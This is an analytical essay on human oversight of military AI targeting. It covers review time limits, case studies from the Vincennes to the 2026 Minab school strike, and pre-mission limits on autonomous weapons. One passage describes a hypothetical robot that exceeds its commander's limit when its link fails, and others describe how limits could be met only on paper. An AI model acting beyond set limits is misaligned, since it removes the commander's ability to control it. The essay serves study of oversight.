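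The most plausible common factor is that haste worsens people's own judgement, which means a lower d′ in signal detection theory. Suppose less time cuts a reviewer's d′ from 2 to 1, with the threshold still at zero. Out of 100 wrong targets and 900 sound ones, the reviewer now catches 69 wrong ones instead of 84, and vetoes 278 sound ones instead of 143. A hurried reviewer can therefore make more of both errors without any increase in automation bias.

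Most of these experiments gave people 10 seconds or less, so they are more relevant to air defence than to an officer reviewing a list of buildings. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists at work are usually short of time because they have many cases, not because of a countdown. The same is probably true of targeting officers, but nobody in these experiments had 200 more cases waiting.

### The five-second minimum

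Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to give a human at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would be the default for attacks on people and on "platforms", such as ships and vehicles. It would exclude defences that cannot wait that long, such as systems that shoot down artillery shells, and Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles from rockets and missiles. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, as long as they notified Congress.

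The group explains the five-second figure in *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, relying mainly on research about drivers who take back control from an automated car. It argues that people with less than about three seconds can't build even a minimal understanding of the situation. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less. Five seconds is in the middle of that range.

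The main driving study doesn't support the number very well. Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and estimate each car's speed relative to their own. Their placement of the cars stopped improving once the clips reached 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. Performance also depended heavily on the complexity of the traffic, so Lu and colleagues concluded that nobody can recommend one lead time for every situation.

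The participants' task was also easier in some ways than checking a target. They were young, knew a question was coming and had nothing else to do. They had to report the cars' positions and speeds, but not what the cars were for or whether anyone could lawfully destroy them. Lu and colleagues thought their results might underestimate the time a real driver needs.

People also differ widely in how much time they need. In a simulator study of 26 drivers, described in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), drivers doing a second task took longer to respond. The Irish Times' *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show* reports that people took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to switch to manual control, so five seconds would have been more than enough for the fastest but too short for the slowest.

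To support an upper limit on decision time, Americans for Responsible Innovation cites research in which soldiers became worse at telling friend from foe when the positions on their displays were about 10 seconds out of date. This is a reason to keep displays current, but it doesn't show that soldiers do worse if they spend 10 seconds looking at a current display.

The group also cites a Patriot crew that had less than 10 seconds before it shot down a British aircraft, and says that the difference between manual and automatic operation becomes meaningless in so short a time. If so, the group's five-second minimum isn't enough either. The group concedes that the minimum only makes a fix possible, and presents it as one precondition for oversight, along with training, better displays and a command culture in which operators feel responsible for questioning the machine.

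The law's effect would depend on whether it required only that five seconds pass or that a human spend five seconds looking at each recommendation. If only the delay were required and 20 recommendations appeared together, their timers could run at once, leaving a single operator a quarter of a second for each. The effect would also depend on what happens when the timer runs out. The group says it wants semi-autonomous operation to be the norm, but if the law required only a delay, a weapon could attack after five seconds without any human response, and the human would be on the loop instead of in it.

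The minimum is also far too low for planned strikes. One officer who spent five seconds on each of 1,000 targets would finish in 83 minutes and comply fully. Services and commanders could demand longer reviews where there are many civilians or the target is ambiguous, but the proposal wouldn't require them to. A minimum meant for emergencies could become the normal review time, since a unit could point to the statute and say it had given its officers the time Congress thought necessary.

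The exclusions are sensible for a system that can only hit projectiles, but riskier for one that can also hit crewed aircraft. If Congress excluded a whole air-defence system because it sometimes has to stop missiles, the system could also fire without delay at an airliner it had mistaken for a missile. An exclusion based on the type of target has a similar weakness, because the software classifies the target. A commander could also use the waiver without Congress's agreement, though Congress would learn of it, and the proposal sets no limit on how long a waiver could last.

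Still, the rule would require someone to claim an exclusion or sign a waiver to leave a human out. At present, a Pentagon programme can speed up its weapons without explaining why that is necessary. Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons whom the group quotes, thinks that many weapons could keep a human in the loop with little delay, because the person would only authorise the target, not steer the weapon. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that five seconds would be a disadvantage against an enemy whose weapons attack at machine speed. This objection is serious for duels between ships or aircraft but weak for strikes on buildings.

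### Which decisions leave enough time

The times for missiles and drones below come from the worked examples, so a different radar or interceptor would change them.

| Decision | Time for a human | What limits it | What a human can realistically do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a rocket-propelled grenade fired at a tank | None; the defence works in milliseconds | Physics | Switch the system on beforehand |
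| Stop a 900 m/s missile first seen at 2 km | Less than 2 seconds | Physics | Switch on automatic mode beforehand |
| Stop the same missile first seen at 25 km | About 6 to 19 seconds | Physics | Approve or halt an interception after a hurried check |
| Stop 100 drones arriving within a minute, with five operators | 3 to 12 seconds per drone | Physics and staffing | Approve fire on the raid as a group |
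| Strike a vehicle that may soon move | Often minutes | How long the vehicle stays, and whether a reviewer is free | Review the target, or let it go |
| Strike a building on a planned list | Hours or days | Staffing | Review every target in full |

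## What happened when people were meant to check machine targeting in war?

Armed forces have put people between a machine's output and a weapon for decades. In some of the worst mistakes, somebody could have stopped the attack and didn't. The reasons reported by investigators and journalists vary. An American crew in 1988 misread accurate data, and a Patriot crew in 2003 believed a false label. In Gaza and Iran, by most accounts, the people checking targets had little time and poor information.

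### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus bound for Dubai took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's crew believed it was an F-14 fighter diving towards them.

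The ship's Aegis system had tracked the aircraft from soon after take-off, and its data were largely right. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's formal investigation, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. The tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily in a civilian air corridor and replying to identification queries with a code typical of civilian traffic. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to work out from the data that this was an airliner. It is therefore more accurate to say that they misread the system's data than that they overruled the system.

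Two errors mattered most. First, an operator reported a reply in a mode that only military aircraft use. Investigators thought he had probably left his equipment set to listen at the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Second, shortly before the launch, crew members called out that the aircraft was descending, although the tapes show it was still climbing. The display gave altitude as a number, so operators had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

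Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and the gunboats took up much of his attention. The ship broadcast warnings, but most went out on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain acknowledged him, but the reports of a descending fighter continued.

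Fogarty thought that stress and fixation on the task had led the crew to distort the data unconsciously. They knew that Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and they were already in a battle, so they interpreted each new report as part of the attack they expected. Their error was close to the opposite of automation bias, since a crew that believed the numbers on its screens would have seen that the aircraft was climbing, which did not fit an attack. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, later wrote that he had judged the same aircraft no threat.

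The evidence about what the machine showed is excellent because the tapes recorded it, but the evidence about the crew's thinking depends on what they remembered afterwards. The Navy was also investigating itself, and its public report left out that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters, a fact that Admiral William Crowe, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, acknowledged in 1992.

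### The Patriot shootings, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within eleven days and killed three aircrew. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew sent an identification query, got no answer and fired in self-defence.

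According to the board of inquiry that Britain's Ministry of Defence set up, the crew had about one minute to decide. That is far longer than the 10 seconds that Americans for Responsible Innovation cites, though it is still short if the object really is a missile. The board, whose findings the ministry published in 2004, also found problems that went back well before that minute:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were much broader than the threat from Iraq required.
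- The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded one set of codes for recognising friendly aircraft.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which cut the crew off from the wider picture of air traffic.
- The crew had trained to recognise generic threats, with little practice at spotting false alarms.

Nothing on the crew's screen contradicted the software. Their best remaining check was to wait, and the board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been frightening, because the software had labelled the aircraft a missile and the crew were its apparent target.

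The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, which a Patriot unit mistook for a ballistic missile on 2 April. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the unit was keeping its launchers on standby as a precaution. When a missile track appeared, an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it launched as soon as it could. If this account is right, nobody approved the shot that killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

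In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review of Patriot's performance. The panel said that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. The panel put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at roughly 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, a system that recognised every real missile but mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile would raise four false alarms for each true one, so a crew that always trusted the alarm would be wrong 80% of the time.

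The panel also found that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had performed poorly, and that exercises had revealed the problem before the war. Inquiries from two countries therefore agree on the main causes of the shootings, although much of the American material remains secret and less has been published about the Hornet case than about the Tornado case.

### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known account of machine targeting in Gaza is *‘Lavender’*, by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham about a system that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak, the system had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

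According to these officers, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then let officers treat Lavender's list almost as an order, without requiring them to examine the underlying data or ask why the software had chosen someone. The people wrongly marked reportedly included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or used his old phone.

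One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This check could catch an error if the software had marked a woman, but not if it had wrongly marked a man, such as a policeman or a militant's cousin.

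If the sample was representative, a list of 37,000 names contained about 3,700 mistakes. On this account, commanders knew the error rate and accepted it. They also decided how many bystanders could die with each target. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Those decisions probably affected more lives than the analysts' 20-second checks did.

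The shortage of time was also a choice. Reviewing each of the 37,000 names for ten minutes would have taken about 6,200 hours, or a month's work for 26 analysts working eight hours a day. More time alone would not have been enough, because the analysts would still have needed to open the underlying evidence.

The Israeli military denied the central claims in a statement published by the Guardian in April 2024. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and called its information systems "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it is lawful to attack.

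The two accounts differ less about the software than they seem to, because a database that cross-references intelligence could also produce a score. They conflict directly over what the analysts did. The officers admitted taking part in something discreditable, which makes it less likely that they invented it, and their accounts support one another. But six people cannot describe the practice of every unit, and the military's description of what analysts must do doesn't establish what they did in October 2023. Logs of how long each file stayed open could settle this, but no independent investigator has published any.

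### Maven in Iran and the school at Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, software that Palantir built for the Pentagon. The total reached 13,000 within a month.

Maven combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and lets staff plan a strike in one program. It can also suggest targets, rank them and propose munitions, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials confirmed the Pentagon used Maven to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons. Anthropic's language model Claude worked alongside Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported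 that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest.

On the first morning, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), an organisation that documents civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, including 123 children, and lists them by name. Weapons experts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. The building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base, but it was walled off from the base some time between 2013 and 2016.

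A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. If so, the mistake was in choosing the target rather than in aiming the missiles. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime, a finding that the US government rejects. Press accounts attribute the mistake to old intelligence, warnings that staff overlooked and too much reliance on AI.

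The first of these has the most support. Airwars quotes people who had heard the preliminary findings as saying that officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, so the note never reached the people who needed it.

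Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, said the base had probably been on a target list Central Command had compiled over decades. Staff would normally look at such a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they had only the old file and a recent photograph, they would have had little reason to doubt it. Yet evidence of the school was easy to find. Satellite images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, and the school had a website with photographs of its pupils.

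The claim about ignored warnings is more serious because, if true, people had a reason to doubt the file. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly alerted staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff passed over the alerts for "expediency". An alert about a file's age doesn't show that a building has become a school, but it is a prompt to check again, and a new check would probably have revealed the change.

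The claim about AI comes mainly from a Bloomberg investigation in September. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review described a series of preventable failures, including over-reliance on Palantir's technology, as Torpey (2026) recounts in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, gives more of Bloomberg's detail. Vetting that used to take hours took minutes with Maven, and some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. It did not flag the Minab file, and taking the lack of a warning as reassurance is a textbook error of omission.

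This is hard to reconcile with CNN's account that the software did raise alerts. Both could be true if one program issued routine notices about old files while staff expected a specific objection from another program. People who see the same notice on hundreds of files soon stop reading it.

In March, Albergotti's sources had said that AI was not to blame, and thought that software comparing old and new satellite images might have caught the change. By October, Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts can be true, since software can recommend a site because people listed it wrongly years before. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believes a human made the final decision, but the Pentagon has not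 confirmed this.

The error in the Minab school strike was about who was using the building, which recognising objects in a picture may not reveal. This makes one widely quoted statistic less relevant than it seems. Livingstone (2026) notes in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that Pentagon data from 2024 put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, against 84% for human analysts.

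Staff shortages made this worse. The Pentagon had cut by 90% the teams that help draw up lists of protected sites, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). Erfan adds that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no such specialist reviewed Minab. Meanwhile, commanders reportedly added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war (Washington Post, cited in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*).

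Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The government did supply the false entry, but that does not answer the charge that officers relied on Maven for a check it was not making. Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature that re-examines intelligence for inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

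The Pentagon's findings would resolve much of this, but it had not published them by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Investigators had given theirs to Central Command in April. In an account carried by Egypt Independent, an official blamed the delay on the need to look further into failures that went back years. The deaths and the type of missile are well established, and the outdated file is nearly as certain, but the evidence for AI's role comes from anonymous officials.

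### What a rule requiring approval would have changed

A rule requiring a human to approve every lethal strike would probably have made a difference in only one of the five episodes below.

| Episode | Main causes | Did a human approve the attack? | Would the rule have changed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Stress, expectation of an attack, a display that hid the climb | Yes, the captain | No |
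| Tornado, 2003 | Broad software criteria, missing identification data, trust in the label | Yes, the Patriot crew | No |
| Hornet, 2003 | A false track, and an order given while automatic mode was on | Apparently not | Possibly |
| Lavender, as the officers describe it | Commanders' orders, a known error rate, no look at the evidence | Yes, in about 20 seconds | No |
| Minab, 2026 | Outdated data, alerts that staff skipped, haste, reliance on software | Probably | Probably not |

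The benefit of requiring human approval is uncertain even for the Hornet. An operator who saw a ballistic missile on the screen and had seconds to respond might well have approved the shot.

Requiring human approval does not change the machine's design. It would not have narrowed the Patriot's criteria or put an arrow beside the airliner's altitude. It doesn't reduce workload either, and could increase it if an army added approvals without adding staff. It also might not change orders. The commanders who reportedly let analysts rely on Lavender's list could have kept that policy and still complied with the rule, because an analyst clicked to approve each target.

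Most forms of approval fail when the underlying data is wrong. At Minab, the false entry in the official database came from human intelligence work, so an officer who consulted the database without using AI would have seen the same error. A bill in the US House calls for a check on targets that does not rely on AI, but such a check would have caught the error only if it used a source that did not derive from that database, such as a recent satellite image or the school's website.

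Bias played a part in several of these episodes, in different forms. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted the label their system gave it, and some staff at Central Command may have trusted the absence of a warning. The crew of the Vincennes trusted their own expectations. Telling operators to be more sceptical of their machines, as the Patriot cases might suggest, would have been bad advice for the Vincennes crew.

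In two of the cases, software could have checked the people's decisions. A simple alert that the contact was still climbing might have saved the airliner, and an automatic comparison of satellite images might have saved the school. This lends some support to the view that a second check doesn't have to be human, although an alert helps only if somebody acts on it.

We can't tell from these cases how often human review fails, because each is well known only because an attack went wrong. When a reviewer removes a school from a target list, there is no attack for journalists to investigate. Militaries rarely publish their failures either. When the US military admitted that an earlier series of strikes using computer vision had killed one civilian, Airwars thought it would be the first time any military had acknowledged civilian harm from AI-assisted strikes.

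### Who takes the blame

If people approve attacks but cannot catch the mistakes, their approval may mainly determine who gets blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish makes this argument in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish thinks the human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

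She argues that automation spreads control among designers, managers, software and operators, but people still assign responsibility as if one person were at the controls. After an accident, the operator is the easiest person to find and the last one who could have acted, so investigators and the public tend to blame the operator for a result that others did more to cause.

One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but not whether it had closed. The valve was stuck open, and the operators wrongly concluded that it was shut. They got much of the blame, even though the panel had misled them.

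The Patriot operators who shot down the Tornado fit this pattern fairly well. They had a false label, no identification codes that would help, and training that taught them to fire. A Lavender analyst facing trial for a strike on a policeman would fit it too, because commanders had set the pace and accepted the error rate. A rule that requires a signature for every strike would guarantee that there is always such a person, whether or not he had a real chance to prevent the harm.

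The main objection is that the nearest operator in these wars has seldom been punished for the failure. Fogarty recommended a letter of censure for one officer on the Vincennes, but the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, declined to issue it. Captain Rogers later received a medal for his time in command. The US government has not announced any punishment over Minab. Judging by these cases, states shield their operators as well as their machines from blame, which leaves victims with nobody to hold responsible.

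Elish could answer that blame doesn't have to mean punishment. The Navy's investigators praised the performance of Aegis and blamed the Vincennes disaster mainly on human error, which drew attention away from a display that made a climbing aircraft look much like a diving one. That answer works well for the Vincennes but less well for Minab. Albergotti's sources blamed analysts who had built target lists over many years, far removed from whoever approved the strike, and the Pentagon has not publicly identified that person.

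## Can limits set before a mission count as human oversight?

In most of those cases, the human check came minutes or seconds before the weapon fired. Many states would accept a much earlier check. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* says the chair of the Geneva talks asked delegations whether people could exercise control "before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". With an earlier check, a commander would oversee a weapon by restricting what it can do, and nobody would approve individual strikes. The expert group's 2023 report already called on states to limit the weapons' targets, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

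Setting limits before each mission puts every mission under human oversight, but no human reviews the individual targets. The limits can't catch a particular mistake, but they can keep a weapon out of situations where it would make one.

### How each limit works

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that before activating an autonomous weapon, the commander must make sure that every strike it could make would be lawful, whatever triggers the strike and wherever and whenever it happens. Nobody could do that for a weapon free to roam a country for a week. Each limit on what can trigger a strike, where the weapon can operate or how long it stays active reduces the number of possible strikes the commander has to consider.

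A limit on target types works best if the target's legal status can't change during the mission. A weapon sent to destroy a bus carrying soldiers may hit it later, when the passengers are civilians. The target should also be hard to confuse with anything civilian. An enemy submarine has a distinctive sonar signature, but a utility truck that soldiers have taken over looks like the trucks in which civilians flee. Earlier drafts from Geneva limited the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, but the draft that went into the final session did not, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

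Limiting a weapon to one area lets staff study the homes, roads and clinics there. The limit depends on the weapon determining its position correctly, so an enemy who feeds it false satellite-navigation signals could cause it to operate outside that area.

A limit on duration matters because the commander's information goes out of date. Suppose that each minute there is a 1% chance of something happening that would make a strike unlawful. The chance that it has happened is 5% after five minutes and 26% after 30 minutes. A Harpy can search for two and a half hours, according to a source that Sari cites, and by then the chance is 78%.

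A cap on the number of strikes limits the damage from a fault. A swarm that makes 50 strikes with an error rate of 2% should hit about one wrong target. But if a software fault makes it classify every bus as a troop carrier, it could hit 50 buses. A cap of five strikes would limit that to five.

The ban on a system changing its own mission protects the other limits. It has to cover machine learning during the mission, as the December draft from Geneva did. Otherwise, a weapon might keep to its assigned category, "rocket launchers", while its software learns to classify more kinds of objects as launchers. Sari warns that a system that adjusts its own target profiles may be changing the commander's legal classification instead of applying it. Freezing the recognition software at launch would prevent this.

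Someone can deactivate a weapon only if the link to it works and they know of a reason to do so. If users can't intervene, the ICRC wants the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that switches it off. A timer still works when the link is jammed, but one set to end the mission after 30 minutes can't prevent a bad strike 12 minutes in.

### One munition, 100 square kilometres, 30 minutes

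A hypothetical loitering munition, modelled on the Harpy, is allowed to strike only enemy air-defence radars in a 10 by 10 km area for 30 minutes. It carries one warhead and a library of hostile radar signals.

The commander can foresee quite a lot. Every radar in the library is a military objective, and there will be at most one strike. If the warhead is dangerous within 50 metres, it will endanger less than a ten-thousandth of the square. But the commander doesn't know which part of the square that will be, because the radar could be anywhere in it.

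The radar could also move. At 40 km/h, a lorry-mounted radar covers 20 km in half an hour, more than the square's 14 km diagonal, so it could leave an empty field, stop beside almost any house in the square and start transmitting again. Civilians driving at the same speed could reach the square from up to 20 km away before the mission ends, so the commander has to consider traffic from about 2,160 square kilometres. Cutting the mission to five minutes reduces that area to about 270 square kilometres.

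| What happens after launch | What the munition does | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The radar stops transmitting | Breaks off | Nothing more is needed |
| The radar moves next to a house | Attacks | Excluding inhabited parts of the square |
| A bus stops beside the radar | Attacks | Excluding roads, or adding a camera and a rule to break off |
| Friendly troops capture the radar while it is transmitting | Attacks | A recall signal |
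| The enemy puts a decoy transmitter on a clinic | Attacks | Excluding the clinic, or adding a second kind of sensor |
| A ceasefire begins | Attacks | A recall signal, or a shorter mission |

Sari thinks the commander can't finish judging proportionality at launch, because nobody yet knows which radar the munition will strike. He sees three ways to deal with this. The munition could send its sensor data to a person who decides, but that takes time and needs a communications link. The software could decide, but almost everyone agrees that AI isn't yet good enough at this, and a munition carries far less computing power than a headquarters. Or the munition could break off its attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, but that would make it much less useful. Like the ICRC's standard, these difficulties favour short missions in places without civilians.

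### Ukraine's drones under jamming

In Ukraine, it is harder to say where a human's choice ends. An operator typically steers a small attack drone by watching its video, but jammers and hills often cut the connection close to the target. With automatic final guidance, the operator marks a vehicle on the screen while the connection still works. The software tracks that vehicle in the camera image and steers the drone into it.

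Under the ICRC's definition, locking on to a target that a person has already chosen doesn't make a drone an autonomous weapon. Human oversight still covers 100% of targets. But as with the Switchblade, nobody can call off the strike once the link is lost. A drone that locks on from 500 metres and flies at 25 metres per second reaches its target 20 seconds later, even if the crew have climbed out to surrender.

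Jamming doesn't always force this choice. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't block, so the operator can keep control until impact. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag.

A drone with automatic guidance may also lose sight of its target, for example behind trees. It could then abort, search for the same vehicle or attack a similar-looking one. If its software allows it to attack a different vehicle, it is an autonomous weapon, even though the aircraft is the same. Sari describes a similar choice with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb. Its manufacturer has said that the user's policy determines whether the bomb may attack a different target if it can't find the assigned one.

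The best public evidence suggests that people were still choosing most targets in early 2025. Kateryna Bondar, who studied Ukraine's military AI that year for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found that AI mainly assisted operators, who still decided what to attack. She also reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%, so armies have a strong incentive to use it more.

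Her study is more than a year and a half old, and there are exceptions, such as Ukraine's Octopus interceptor and, reportedly, Russia's V2U. These two examples don't show how common autonomous strikes are. Investigators can sometimes learn from wreckage what a drone was able to do, but that doesn't reveal whether a person had marked the target.

### Two conditions for meaningful control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a way to judge these cases in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapt a theory of free will, on which people control their actions if those actions respond to reasons and come from a process that is their own. For machines, this becomes two conditions:

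1. Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
2. Tracing: someone involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike, and approval doesn't guarantee that either condition is met. If an officer approves a name in 20 seconds without seeing the evidence, reasons to spare that person may have no effect on what the system does.

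The radar munition partly meets the tracking condition. One reason to attack a radar is that it helps the enemy shoot down aircraft. The munition responds to that reason, because it breaks off when the radar goes silent. A bus parked beside the radar is a reason not to attack, but the munition doesn't respond to it. Limits don't make the munition respond to more reasons, but they can keep it away from buses by confining it to emptier areas, where there are fewer reasons it needs to respond to.

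Tracing depends on how well the commander understands the munition. A commander who knows only that it "attacks radars" can't tell whether a weather radar at a nearby airport resembles anything in the munition's target library. The campaign group Article 36 raised this problem in *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, criticising the draft for not clearly requiring users to understand the system and its likely effects where they use it.

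### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that control is the wrong goal. Close supervision needs a reliable link, which an enemy can attack, and it gives up much of the speed that makes autonomy useful. They prefer to extend "mission command", under which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and a subordinate decides how to carry out the mission. The phrase "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who proposed directives modelled on the instructions patients leave about their future medical care.

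The main example is a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and orders the robot to report back if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The robot sends a message, but it fails, and the robot takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through the detour and approves it.

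Hepworth and colleagues present this as the disciplined initiative a commander would want from a human subordinate, though a human, unlike a machine, can stand trial for exceeding orders. It is sensible for an ambulance but would be alarming in a weapon, because the limit stopped applying as soon as the link failed, which is when a commander most depends on it. A munition confined to one square might follow a radar into the next because its software inferred that the commander's real aim was to destroy the radar. Approval after the strike would not help anyone it had killed by mistake.

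Meaningful human command could still suit weapons if they could depart from their orders only to do less. A weapon that lost contact could wait, turn back or abort, but it could not widen its area of operation, extend its operating time or add targets.

### Control through design

Michael Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, would put most of the control even earlier. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he imagines soldiers who have heard that a white van poses a threat. Any white van could contain explosives or a family, so they look for clues, such as how it moves and whether its behaviour is unusual for the area. Santoro argues that if these clues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the situation is too new for a model trained on a lot of data, he doubts that one frightened person will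 do better.

Someone has to decide how many missed threats to accept to avoid killing a family. Santoro thinks commanders and designers should decide this beforehand, in line with the law and the rules of engagement. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong instead of reconsidering individual strikes.

In signal detection terms, Santoro wants institutions to set the threshold c and doesn't want tired operators to move it. This is persuasive because the threshold expresses a value judgement that shouldn't vary with an operator's mood. But setting it well doesn't improve d′, the ability to tell a threat from a family. A person can improve d′ by bringing in new information, such as a call from a soldier who can see inside the van. His criticism applies to operators who know no more than the system, so it doesn't rule out a veto by someone who knows more.

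His monitors would also act too late for some victims. Suppose a fault raises the share of wrongful strikes to 20%, and a monitor needs to see three of them to recognise a pattern. On average, the system will have made 15 strikes by then. Stopping it protects later targets, but not the victims of those three strikes. Even this assumes the monitor learns immediately which strikes were wrongful, and in war that can take weeks.

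Santoro would hold engineers and procurement officers accountable as well as soldiers, and would distinguish honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, as military justice already does. That would be fairer than blaming only the nearest operator, but investigators would need records that connect a design choice to a death.

### How tight the limits would have to be

Critics object that a general permission isn't a judgement about a particular target. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) discusses uncrewed American aircraft that would fly with a crewed fighter, whose pilot would "call plays" for them. It is unclear whether that pilot would be in the loop or on the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, regards a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

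Limits can meet the legal part of this objection if the judgement would be the same for every target the weapon could strike. A commander could test this by working out the worst strike the limits allow and asking whether it would be right to order it knowingly. Examining each radar separately would add little if the worst case is a radar in an empty desert, but the limits are too loose if it is a radar beside a school. Weapons that target people will almost always fail this test, because a soldier can surrender or collapse wounded at any moment, and a sensor may not recognise it. Limits don't resolve the strict dignity argument, since the radar's crew would still die without anyone having considered them individually.

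Circumstances can also change after launch. Short missions reduce this risk, as does requiring the weapon to break off its attack if it loses track of its position or detects civilians. A recall signal also helps if it isn't jammed. But the ICRC says that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions alone. If a commander could feasibly use another weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, the law may require it.

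An army could also comply on paper by approving ever larger missions. A commander could sign one 30-day order covering a square of 100 by 100 km. In area multiplied by time, this mission would be 144,000 times as large as the radar mission, yet each would have one signature, and coverage counted by mission would be 100% in both cases. Splitting the month into half-hour missions would add no human oversight if the software renewed each one automatically.

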